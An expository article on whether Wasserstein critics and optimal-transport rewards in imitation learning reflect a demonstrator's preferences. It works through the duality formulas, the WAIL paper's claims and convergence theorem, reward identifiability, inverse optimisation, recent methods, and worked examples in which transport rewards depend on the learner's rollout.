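# Whether Wasserstein critics and transport rewards encode a demonstrator's preferences

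## How optimal transport turns demonstrations into a reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of a person or program performing it, without being given a score for good performance. The person or program is the demonstrator (researchers often write "expert"), and the policy being trained is the learner. Optimal transport is an older field of mathematics that studies how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least effort. If the distributions are pictured as two piles of sand, the effort of reshaping one into the other depends on how much sand moves and how far. The least average effort is a Wasserstein distance.

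Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained learners by shrinking the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the demonstrator's. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) is a long survey, and a good part of it covers the many ways of doing this.

All of these methods produce a reward. To improve, the learner needs a number at each step that is higher when it behaves more like the demonstrator, and reinforcement learning can treat that number like any other reward. The number might reflect what the demonstrator wants, or it might measure only the gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's current behaviour. The difference may not matter to an engineer who wants a robot arm to copy a motion, but it should matter a great deal to anyone who hopes to learn people's values from their behaviour.

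### From returns to occupancy measures

The standard formal model of a task is the Markov decision process, a world that moves from state to state in response to actions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is

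$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward $R$ and an algorithm searches for a policy with a high return, but in imitation learning $R$ is not given.

A sum over time is an awkward thing to compare between two agents, so researchers trade it for an average over places. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted distribution of the states and actions it visits:

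$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,q_0(s,a) + \gamma\,q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots\big].$$

Here $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the occupancy measure sum to one. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) describes a process in which the agent follows $\pi$ but, after every step, restarts from a fresh initial state with probability $1-\gamma$. The occupancy measure is the long-run share of time that this agent spends on each state-action pair.

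Expected return then becomes a plain average of reward over the occupancy measure:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that earns a reward of 1 during a fifth of its discounted time, and nothing otherwise, has a return of $10 \times 0.2 = 2$.

Replacing a policy with its occupancy measure loses very little information. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, build on an earlier theorem that policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one: dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total mass at $s$ gives back the policy. The division fails at any state the agent never reaches, so a demonstrator's occupancy measure doesn't determine what that demonstrator would do there. A distribution is a valid occupancy measure only if the mass at each state equals the mass from fresh starts plus the mass that flows in through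 the transition law, so a learner can't pick any distribution and has to find behaviour that produces one.

### Imitation as matching

If a learner's occupancy measure equals the demonstrator's, the two earn the same return under every reward function. A learner can therefore imitate a demonstrator without knowing the demonstrator's goals.

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, never looks at occupancy at all. It fits the demonstrator's actions state by state, as an ordinary prediction problem, and small errors carry the learner into states absent from the recordings, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the long way round: find a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour comes out best, then train a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon asked why anyone should bother with the reward if the aim was only to copy the behaviour. They proved that the two steps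 together solve a matching problem,

$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and $H(\pi)$ is an entropy term that favours random behaviour. The designer's penalty on candidate reward functions is $\psi$, and its convex conjugate $\psi^*$ measures how far the learner's occupancy measure is from the demonstrator's.

If the designer sets no penalty, the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, and the reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers is, up to sign, a Lagrange multiplier on the constraint $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$. The multiplier measures how much the optimal value of the objective would change if the constraint were relaxed slightly. That isn't obviously a preference, although in this case the demonstrator's policy is also the unique optimal policy for the recovered reward when the entropy term is included. The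 disagreement about Wasserstein rewards already arises in this simple case.

Exact matching is impractical with real data because a finite recording omits most state-action pairs in a large environment, and the learner would have to avoid all of them. Practitioners instead minimize a discrepancy that tolerates imperfect matches. Ho and Ermon chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions point by point. Such comparisons work badly when the distributions hardly overlap, as is usually the case early in training.

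*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) gives a simple example of two divergences that fail to register a learner's progress. One distribution is spread evenly along a vertical line and another along a parallel line at distance $|\theta|$. For every nonzero $\theta$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is $\log 2$ and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite, so neither changes even if a learner closes nine tenths of the gap. The Wasserstein-1 distance is $|\theta|$, so it falls steadily as the gap closes.

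### One distance, two formulas

The Wasserstein-1 distance starts from a ground cost $d(x,y)$, which is the distance between two states or two state-action pairs. The designer picks it, or trains a network to supply it. A coupling is a table $\Gamma(x,y)$ of how much mass moves from each learner point $x$ to each demonstrator point $y$. Its rows have to add up to the learner's distribution and its columns to the demonstrator's. The primal form of the distance is the average ground cost of the cheapest coupling:

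$$W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) = \min_{\Gamma}\;\sum_{x,y} d(x,y)\,\Gamma(x,y).$$

A coupling can split the mass at one point among several others. If the learner spends all its time at one point and the demonstrator divides its time equally between two others, the coupling sends half the learner's mass to each of the demonstrator's points.

The dual form makes no mention of moving anything. It is a search over functions $f$ that are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)|$ never exceeds $d(x,y)$:

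$$W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f].$$

The maximising $f$ is called the Lipschitz critic or, in older work, a Kantorovich potential. It is high where the demonstrator spends time and low where the learner does, as far as the limit on its slope allows. Without that limit the formula would be useless, because doubling $f$ would double the gap.

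It isn't obvious that the two formulas agree, but half of the argument is short. Take any coupling and any 1-Lipschitz $f$. Because the coupling has the right row and column sums,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f] = \sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,\big(f(y)-f(x)\big) \le \sum_{x,y}\Gamma(x,y)\,d(x,y).$$

Therefore, no critic's score can exceed the cost of any transport plan. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which is harder to prove, the highest critic score equals the lowest transport cost. The inequality must then be an equality wherever the optimal coupling moves mass, so the best critic $f$ rises at the maximum allowed slope along every route that coupling uses.

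Xiao and colleagues connect the dual to an older method called apprenticeship learning, in which the designer fixes a class of candidate rewards, finds the one on which the learner falls furthest behind the demonstrator, and trains the learner to improve on it. If the class holds every function with values between −1 and 1, the largest shortfall is proportional to the total variation distance, another point-by-point measure. If it holds the 1-Lipschitz functions, the largest shortfall is $W_1$. Choosing a class means assuming what a sensible reward looks like, and in Wasserstein methods the ground cost determines the class.

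One consequence follows directly. Suppose the demonstrator really does have a reward, and that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of ground cost. Then it belongs to the class, apart from scale, and

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_E).$$

The learner can become nearly as good as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standard without anyone identifying that standard. Good imitation scores are therefore weak evidence that training produced the right reward. The bound also depends on how well the ground cost reflects differences in value. A point just short of a cliff edge and a point just past it are close in metres but very far apart in value, which makes $L$ very large.

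### The critic's value and the transport reward

From the dual form comes the simpler reward. Train a critic, then set

$$r(s,a) = f(s,a).$$

In practice $f$ is a neural network, an idea that Arjovsky and colleagues developed for generating images. Each round of training samples behaviour from the demonstrator and the current learner, adjusts the network to widen the gap between its average outputs on the two, and then uses a reinforcement learning algorithm to improve the policy with $f$ as the reward. Keeping the network Lipschitz is difficult. Arjovsky and colleagues clamped every weight to a small interval after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Later work mostly penalises steep gradients instead. If the network's slope can reach $K$ rather than 1, the maximum gap is $K$ times too large, so the scale of a trained critic's output means little by itself.

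With the exact critic as the reward, the demonstrator's return exceeds the current learner's by $W_1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the dual formula with the discount restored. This ranks the demonstrator above only one policy, the one that supplied the learner's samples. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the Kantorovich potential is a valid reward function in its own right, which is the most direct statement of the optimistic reading.

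The primal form leads to a different reward, for which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, are the clearest source. They start with a large store of recorded trajectories without reward labels, plus one or a few good demonstrations. Take a trajectory with $T$ states and a demonstration with $T'$ states. Give each state in the trajectory mass $1/T$ and each state in the demonstration mass $1/T'$, and compute the cheapest coupling $\Gamma^*$ between the two. Each step of the trajectory then receives minus the cost of moving its own share of mass:

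$$r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T'} c(s_t, s'_{t'})\,\Gamma^*_{t,t'}.$$

In the transport reward, $c$ is again the ground cost, though it no longer has to be a true distance. Suppose the trajectory has five states and the demonstration four, so that each row of the table adds up to 0.20 and each column to 0.25. If the coupling moves 0.15 of a state's mass to one demonstration state at cost 1 and the remaining 0.05 to another at cost 2, the reward for that step is $-(0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2) = -0.25$. The rewards for all five steps add up to minus the transport cost of the whole trajectory.

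Luo and colleagues use the cosine distance between state vectors as their ground cost, so the result is strictly speaking a transport cost and not a Wasserstein distance, a distinction that Zhu and colleagues are careful to make. They add an entropy term so that they can use a fast iterative solver, which makes the coupling slightly more diffuse. They also pass the rewards through an exponential function to bring them into a range that suits downstream algorithms. An ordinary offline algorithm, which learns from stored data without acting in the world, then trains on the data labelled with these rewards. They report that on a standard set of simulated control tasks, a single demonstration was enough to match the same kind of training with the true rewards. The calculation ignores the order of states, so the solver may match the start of one trajectory to the end of the other if that lowers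 the total transport cost.

The critic is a function over all states and actions, including those that neither the demonstrator nor the learner has visited, where its values depend on the slope limit and on how the network extrapolates. The transport reward is defined only at the steps of a trajectory for which the transport problem has been solved. Labeling a state that isn't in any trajectory requires a further rule.

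### Why no method can recover the reward exactly

Even a perfect method would face a limit unrelated to optimal transport, because different rewards can lead to the same choices. Suppose a walker earns one coin for every step towards a door and loses one for every step away. Ignoring the discount, pacing back and forth earns nothing, and any two routes between the same endpoints earn the same total. The payments change the reward at each step but not which of those routes the walker prefers.

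Potential-based shaping is the general version. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, the potential, and add a term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ added on the first step cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ subtracted on the second, and so on indefinitely. If the potential is bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this addition preserves optimal policies. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a bad policy optimal in some environment.

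Two demonstrators with different rewards $R$ and $R'$ may behave identically in every environment anyone could build, in which case no amount of recorded behaviour would tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) generalises this point by treating a data source as a function from rewards to observations. Rewards that produce the same observations form a group, and unlimited data can at best identify the right group. The size of the groups depends on how one models the demonstrator's choices and on how many environments one observes. Whether a large group is a problem depends on how the reward will be used. For computing an optimal policy in the same environment, any reward with the right optimal policies is enough.

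A Kantorovich potential is different from a shaping potential, despite the shared name. Zhu and colleagues, like much of the field, call the critic's output a "shaping reward", but they use the term loosely to mean a dense training signal. Using $f(s)$ itself as the reward pulls the learner towards states where $f$ is high. Using $\gamma f(s') - f(s)$ as the whole reward gives every policy the same return from a given start, so the learner has nothing to learn from it.

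### Three tests and a corridor

A reasonable minimum requirement for treating one of these rewards as the demonstrator's preference is that the reward be identifiable. This means that, with unlimited demonstrations, the method should determine the reward up to a stated class of equivalent rewards, such as those that differ by shaping and scale. A method that returns one of several quite different rewards depending on the random seed does not meet this requirement.

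The reward should also stay the same as the learner changes, because what a person wants does not depend on who is trying to imitate them. If the reward at a given state changes when only the learner's behaviour has changed, it is a learner-relative reward, and at least part of it describes the learner.

Xiao and colleagues give the traditional case for inverse reinforcement learning, which is that a reward is a compact description of a goal and so carries over to unseen states, new environments and different dynamics. For example, someone who wants coffee takes the stairs when the lift is broken. The frozen-reward test checks this directly. Researchers stop updating the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch, and see whether the policy does well, first in the original environment and then in one with a changed transition law.

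A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. A reward of zero everywhere never changes with the learner, but it can't teach a new policy anything. A learner-relative reward might still happen to train a new policy well once frozen.

The tests can be worked out by hand in a corridor with seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, where the ground cost between positions $x$ and $y$ is $|x-y|$ and only position matters for the comparison. Demonstrator A stays at 3. Demonstrator B spends half its time at 0 and half at 4, ignoring travel time. Any learner has only one possible coupling with A, because all of its mass must end up at 3. With B, the mass must be divided between 0 and 4, so whether the time a learner spends at one position is matched to 0 or 4 depends on where it spends the rest of its time. B is also harder to interpret by eye, because its average position is 2, where it never stands.

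## The view that the Lipschitz critic is a valid reward

Xiao and colleagues at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence made the most confident case that the Wasserstein critic is a valid reward. They wanted to fix a fault in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. GAIL trains a network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and it rewards the learner for being hard to distinguish. As the learner improves, the differences between the two shrink, and by the end of training the discriminator's output is useless as a reward. Xiao and colleagues argued that a Wasserstein critic avoids this problem, so that training produces a usable reward function as well as a policy.

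### From apprenticeship learning to a transport problem

Their derivation starts from apprenticeship learning with an entropy term:

$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]\big).$$

The inner part is the learner's largest shortfall under any reward in the class $\mathcal{R}$. Finding the reward that produces it is already a kind of inverse reinforcement learning.

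In its general form, the dual of optimal transport has two functions, one for each distribution:

$$\sup_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho_E}[f(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_\pi}[g(x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(y)+g(x)\le d(x,y).$$

When the ground cost $d$ is a true distance, nothing is lost by setting $g=-f$. The constraint then becomes $f(y)-f(x)\le d(x,y)$, which is the 1-Lipschitz condition, and the objective becomes the inner part of the apprenticeship problem with $f$ in the role of $r$. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the class of 1-Lipschitz functions, the whole problem is therefore

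$$\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + W_1(\rho_\pi,\rho_E).$$

By their Proposition 3.1, the function that solves the transport dual also solves the reward-finding step. This result is the core of the optimistic case, because it means the critic was not just labelled a reward afterwards.

The proposition is correct, but it depends on the choice of reward class. Xiao and colleagues chose Lipschitz functions because reinforcement learning is difficult with sparse and delayed rewards, and smooth rewards are easier to optimise and interpret. That is a good engineering reason, but it is no evidence that demonstrators have smooth preferences.

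GAIL also fits the two-function form. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sample came from the learner, and set $f=\log(1-D)$ and $g=\log D$. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the constraint holds for any non-negative constant $d$. A constant ground cost is the same however far mass moves, so it does not reflect the geometry of the space. And $g$ no longer equals $-f$, so no single function scores both demonstrator and learner. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such potentials might not amount to a valid reward.

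They also work backwards, asking what penalty $\psi$ on cost functions would make Ho and Ermon's general scheme produce the Wasserstein distance. Writing $c=-r$ for the cost and $\langle c,\rho\rangle$ for its average over $\rho$, Proposition 3.2 gives

$$\psi(c)=\sup_{\rho\in\mathcal{B}}\;\langle c,\rho-\rho_E\rangle - W_1(\rho,\rho_E),$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of occupancy measures that some policy can produce. The proof is short. The Wasserstein distance from $\rho_E$ is a supremum of linear functions, hence convex and lower semicontinuous, and taking the convex conjugate of such a function twice returns the original.

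Xiao and colleagues don't work through the formula's implications, but they follow from a little algebra. If $c$ is 1-Lipschitz, the difference in average cost can't exceed the Wasserstein distance, so the penalty is zero. If $c$ is steeper, the penalty is the largest amount by which that difference exceeds the distance for any achievable behaviour. Adding a potential-based shaping term to $c$ changes $\langle c,\rho\rangle$ by the same constant for every $\rho$ in $\mathcal{B}$, so in theory a smooth reward and a jagged one that differs from it only by shaping have the same penalty. In practice, the smoothness of the reward has to come from how the critic is trained.

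### How the training works

Training alternates between critic and policy, as in other critic methods, but Xiao and colleagues keep the critic's slope in check in their own way. With state-action pairs $x$ from the current learner and $y$ from the demonstrations, the critic step nudges the weights uphill on

$$\mathbb{E}_y[r(y)]-\mathbb{E}_x[r(x)]-\frac{1}{4\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\big(r(y)-r(x)-d(x,y)\big)_+^2\Big].$$

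The subscript plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so the last term is nonzero only when the critic rises by more than the ground cost between two points. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an excess of 0.1 on every pair would give a penalty of 0.25, and an excess of 1 would give a penalty of 25. This is the L2 version. An entropic version puts the excess inside an exponential. Both approach the unpenalised transport problem as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and Xiao and colleagues used L2 throughout because they found it more stable.

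The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) with an entropy bonus. TRPO caps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies to limit the size of each update. After enough rounds, the program returns the last policy and critic.

### The claim about the end of training

Xiao and colleagues write that their function "is a valid reward function after training", while GAIL's becomes constant. The second half is easy to verify in the ideal case. The best possible discriminator is

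$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_E(s,a)},$$

and when the two occupancy measures are equal, this is $1/2$ wherever either of them has mass. GAIL's reward, $-\log D$, is then $\log 2$ at every visited state, and a new learner would gain nothing by preferring one of those states to another.

The first half is harder to assess because the paper doesn't formally define "valid". Judging by the paper's usage, a valid reward is a single function that scores both the demonstrator and the learner, doesn't go flat, and has sensible values away from the data. A function could have all of these properties and still be unrelated to the demonstrator's reasons for acting. The critic also isn't guaranteed to stay informative, because once the distributions match exactly, every 1-Lipschitz function, including a constant, maximizes the critic's objective. The contrast with GAIL therefore concerns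 imperfect training, where some gap between the distributions always remains and the ground cost gives the critic a slope across it.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest that the reward could transfer to other tasks where someone can estimate a map from one distribution to another, because optimal transport implicitly learns such a map. They left the justification to future work. Even a perfect critic would supply only part of the map, because a Wasserstein-1 potential gives the direction in which mass should move but not how far.

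### Nine control tasks

The experiments cover nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run. Xiao and colleagues used each problem's built-in reward to train the demonstrators and grade the learners, but withheld it from the learners during training. With a single demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs, average scores on the five locomotion tasks were as follows.

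| Task | Demonstrator | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Wasserstein critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 7,089 | 0 | 5,940 | 7,092 |
| Walker2d | 8,282 | 4 | 355 | 8,032 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,777 | 1,220 | −6,648 | 6,623 |
| Ant | 7,581 | 1,916 | 1,354 | 8,551 |
| Humanoid | 8,267 | 155 | 597 | 8,626 |

These differences are large, although the Humanoid figure has a standard deviation of about 4,100. They shrink with more demonstrations, and GAIL scores higher on Hopper with 4, 10 and 25 demonstrations and on HalfCheetah with 25 and 50. All three methods do well on the easy tasks. The advantage is in learning from very little data, which was very useful in 2019 and still is.

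The result that best supports the preference reading is Humanoid with four demonstrations, where the learner averaged 10,834, well above the demonstrator. The critic may have encoded part of the demonstrator's goal, which the learner then pursued more consistently. But the demonstrator's scores had a standard deviation of more than 3,300, so the four demonstrations may just have been good runs.

Every policy scored in the table was trained alongside a critic that was still changing. Nobody froze the final critic and trained a new policy on it, so the table is strong evidence about how well the policies imitate the demonstrator but weak evidence about whether the critic is a valid reward.

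Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Wasserstein Distance guided Adversarial Imitation Learning with Reward Shape Exploration*, soon ran into a complication. They trained a similar critic on three locomotion tasks but fed it to the learner in six forms, including the raw output $x$, the exponential $e^x$ and the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The raw critic worked on HalfCheetah. On the other two tasks it did no better than random actions, while the three forms that are always positive worked everywhere. (Their closing summary credits the raw form with two tasks out of three, which contradicts their own description of the results.)

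Applying $e^x$ to the critic made the method work in practice, probably because it makes every reward positive. Where a fall ends the episode, a positive reward at every step is a bonus for staying upright, whatever the demonstrations contain. The transport objective does not determine whether rewards are positive, because adding a constant to the critic leaves the objective unchanged. Exponentiation can also reverse preferences. A learner that alternates between states worth 0 and 2 averages 1, less than a learner that stays at 1.2, but after exponentiation the averages are about 4.19 and 3.32. If the critic were the demonstrator's reward, applying $e^x$ would distort it.

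### The Humanoid reward surfaces

Xiao and colleagues examined the learned reward directly. A Humanoid state has 376 dimensions and an action has 17, so they projected the demonstrator's state-action pairs onto two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the plane that captures the most variation in a set of points. They laid a grid over this plane, mapped each grid point back to the full 393 dimensions, computed the reward there and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1.

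The demonstrator's data form two wings in one corner. With one demonstration, the critic's high values concentrate on one wing or the other, but with 80 or more, its values rise smoothly along both. GAIL's surface saturates with few demonstrations, and with 25 it is nearly constant outside the demonstrator's region.

This is decent evidence that the critic is smoother than the discriminator, at least on this plane. The training penalty applies only to pairs of learner and demonstrator samples, so it doesn't directly constrain the slope between two points that nobody visited, and the smoothness there depends on the network. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that much of the grid may lie outside the demonstrator's data. Many of the grid points probably aren't poses that a humanoid body could take.

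The surfaces are much less informative about preferences. Any function that separates the demonstrator from a worse learner will be high where the demonstrator's data are. The surface also changes shape between 1 and 80 demonstrations, although the demonstrator's goal stayed the same. Humanoid has a known reward, and plotting it on the same board would have shown directly whether it agrees with the surface, but the paper has no such plot.

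### Does training end at the demonstrator?

Theorem 4.1 might seem to settle the matter, because it concludes that the algorithm returns a reward $r^*$ and "its corresponding optimal policy". Let $\delta_k$ be the cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence in round $k$. The main condition is

$$\sum_{k}\sqrt{\delta_k}<\infty.$$

The proof first holds the critic fixed. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance between successive policies by $\sqrt{\delta_k/2}$, so the objective changes by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\delta_k}$ per round. Since the sum of these bounds is finite, the objective converges. The proof then assumes that the objective is concave in the critic's weights and concludes that the critic converges too.

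The argument doesn't use the direction of the policy's steps, so it would also hold for a learner that took random steps of shrinking size. It would hold even if every $\delta_k$ were zero. The learner would then stay at its starting policy, and the critic would converge to the function that best separates that untrained policy from the demonstrator. The theorem proves that training converges, but not that it converges to the demonstrator or that the final policy is optimal for the final critic.

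The condition can prevent the learner from matching the demonstrator. Suppose the cap starts at 0.01 and falls to a quarter of its value each round. The policy can then move at most about 0.071 in the first round, 0.035 in the second, 0.018 in the third and so on, which adds up to 0.14 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. If the demonstrator's policy is farther than that from the initial one, the learner can't match it.

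The experimental results are good, but the theorem doesn't explain them because the experiments don't meet its conditions. Xiao and colleagues kept the cap at 0.01 in every round, so the sum grows by 0.1 per round without limit. Their critic was also a neural network, whose objective is not in general concave in its weights.

### Convergence proofs for a simpler problem

Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning, which applies the same idea to planning, has stronger guarantees. For example, a manager might draw up shift schedules by weighing several criteria, such as honouring holiday requests, levelling the workload and training staff. Each situation $s$ has a set of feasible schedules, and the manager is assumed to pick the one with the highest weighted total $\phi^{\mathsf T}a$, where $a$ lists the schedule's scores on the criteria and $\phi$ lists the weights. The task is to find the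 weights from past schedules.

Kitaoka and Eto (2023), in *A proof of convergence of inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization*, replace the full class of Lipschitz functions with weighted sums of known criteria. They then minimise

$$F(\phi)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big(\phi^{\mathsf T}a(\phi,s^{(n)})-\phi^{\mathsf T}a^{(n)}\Big),$$

in which $a^{(n)}$ is the manager's actual choice and $a(\phi,s^{(n)})$ is the best available choice under weights $\phi$. So $F$ is the average amount by which the manager's choices fall short of the optimum, judged by the candidate weights. Each update lowers the weight on criteria where the program's schedules score higher than the manager's and raises it where they score lower.

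Because $F$ is convex, Kitaoka and Eto can prove that the best weights found so far come within any chosen error of the minimum after finitely many steps. The proof requires a closed convex set of allowed weights, compact sets of choices, an attainable minimum, and step sizes that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum. That last requirement is the reverse of the one in Theorem 4.1, and it lets the procedure move as far as it needs to. General Wasserstein critics lack this guarantee because their objective need not be convex in the network's weights. However, the proof covers a version of the problem with the order of maximising and minimising swapped, and Kitaoka and Eto note that the swap may change the answer.

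The companion paper *A proof of imitation of Wasserstein inverse reinforcement learning for multi-objective optimization* (2023) addresses imitation, which convergence alone didn't establish. If some weights $\phi_0$ make all the manager's choices optimal and $F(\phi)<\varepsilon$, then under the learned weights each of the $N$ observed choices is within $\varepsilon N$ of the best available. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, if the average difference in scores is zero, the program's choices equal the manager's in every observed case.

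The method therefore recovers a set of weights that explains the choices, but these weights may differ from $\phi_0$. For example, suppose schedule A scores 3 on holidays and 1 on workload, schedule B scores 1 on holidays and 2 on workload, and the two weights add up to 1. The manager prefers A whenever the weight on holidays exceeds one third. Holiday weights of 0.4 and 0.9 therefore lead to the same choice, and the loss is zero at both values. Seeing more choices narrows the range of weights that fit.

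Follow-up work has mostly aimed for speed and exactness. *Exact Solution to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization of MILPs in Finite Time* (2024) covers problems with whole-number decisions, such as scheduling, and gives conditions under which the loss reaches exactly zero in finitely many steps. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) derives explicit bounds on the number of steps. In both papers, the goal is still to find weights that make every observed choice optimal.

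*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (2026) points out that when the observed choices are suboptimal, the loss is positive even at the true weights. In the scheduling example, suppose the manager's true weight on holidays is 0.4, so that A is worth 1.8 and B is worth 1.6, but the manager picks B by mistake. The loss is 0.2 at the true weight and zero at 0.3, because B is better under that weight. The method therefore favors 0.3 over 0.4 and treats the mistake as a preference. The paper proposes looking for weights whose solutions outperform the observed choices, which is useful for scheduling but is no longer an attempt to explain what the manager did.

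### What recent users of critics claim

Researchers who build on the Wasserstein critic today tend to claim less for it than Xiao and colleagues did. In *Noise-Guided Transport*, Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis (2026) aim for a reward that "distinguishes expert from agent". To build their critic, they initialise one network at random and freeze it, then train a second network to match its outputs on the demonstrator's data and differ from them on the learner's. The mismatch, $h$, is low for the demonstrator and high for the learner, and the reward is $e^{-h}$. If $h$ is 1-Lipschitz, training it amounts to estimating the Wasserstein-1 distance.

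The method learns humanoid gaits from as few as 20 recorded transitions and beats a conventional Wasserstein critic in the paper's tests. The paper concludes that minimising the transport distance is "not the whole story", or at least that the distance is hard to estimate well. Two critics built for the same distance produced learners of quite different quality, so the distance alone doesn't explain what a learner gets from a critic. The learner's samples also come from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so the reward contrasts the demonstrator with a mix of the learner's earlier policies. The paper mentions human preferences only in an appendix on related work.

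Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, focus on the ground cost. A critic that uses straight-line distance can be badly wrong, because a state just behind a wall may be close to the demonstrator's position but have no route to it. They first train an embedding on 10,000 state pairs from random behaviour, so that distances reflect which states can be reached from which, and then train an ordinary critic in the embedded space. Across four locomotion tasks, with one demonstration that records states but no actions, the average normalised score is 99 with the embedding and 74 without it. In a medium-sized maze with slightly perturbed starting positions, the average is 143 with the embedding and −17 without it.

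They describe the critic as a discriminator, a reward and a transport dual function at once, which sounds like the 2019 position. But the embedding comes from random movement, so it changes the reward without adding information about the demonstrator. The learner also maximises a bounded, positive transformation of the critic, as in *Noise-Guided Transport*, so the exact identity behind Proposition 3.1 no longer covers this reward.

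A smaller maze allows a rare comparison between the learned reward and the true one, which is 1 within half a metre of the goal and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that learners trained with the critic did better than learners trained on the true reward. The critic is easier to learn from partly because it differs from the true reward, increasing towards the goal from far away instead of staying at 0 until the learner is close.

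## The view that transport rewards are defined relative to the learner

A Lipschitz critic has a value at every state, whereas a transport reward is one step's share of a trajectory's total transport cost. If the learner changes one step, the reward for another step can change too. On the sceptical view, the transport reward is therefore a training signal that can move a particular learner towards a particular recording, but it doesn't measure how much the demonstrator values a state.

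Nobody seems to have argued for this view at length. Most of the case for it comes from passing remarks by the methods' inventors, often made while explaining why their algorithm needs an extra component.

### One position, two rewards

The problem already appears with demonstrator B, which divides its time equally between positions 0 and 4 of the corridor. If a recording of B has one step at each position and the learner also acts for two steps, each learner step has mass 1/2 and each recorded position can receive 1/2.

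If the learner visits 0 and then 4, a rollout written (0, 4), the solver matches each position to itself and both rewards are 0. If the learner stays at 0 for both steps, half of its total mass has to travel four units, so the transport cost is 2. The symmetric coupling treats the two identical steps alike and sends 1/4 from each step to position 0 and 1/4 to position 4. The reward at each step is

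$$-\left(\tfrac14\times 0+\tfrac14\times 4\right)=-1.$$

So position 0 gets a reward of 0 in one rollout and −1 in the other, although B's behaviour and the ground cost are the same in both. Adding the action to the state doesn't always remove this dependence on the rollout. For example, in four-step rollouts, staying at 0 on the first step gets a reward of 0 in (0, 0, 4, 4) and −0.5 in (0, 0, 0, 0).

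Unlike an ordinary reward $R(s,a)$, the transport reward for a step can also depend on what happens next. If a learner is at 0 on the first of two steps, its reward for that step isn't determined until the second step. It will be 0 if the learner goes to 4 and −1 if it stays.

Even the reward of −1 is partly a convention. A coupling that sends all of the first step's mass to 0 and all of the second step's mass to 4 also has a transport cost of 2, but its rewards are 0 and −2. Both couplings are optimal, so the transport problem determines the total reward but not how it is divided between the two steps. The entropy term that most implementations add favours the even split.

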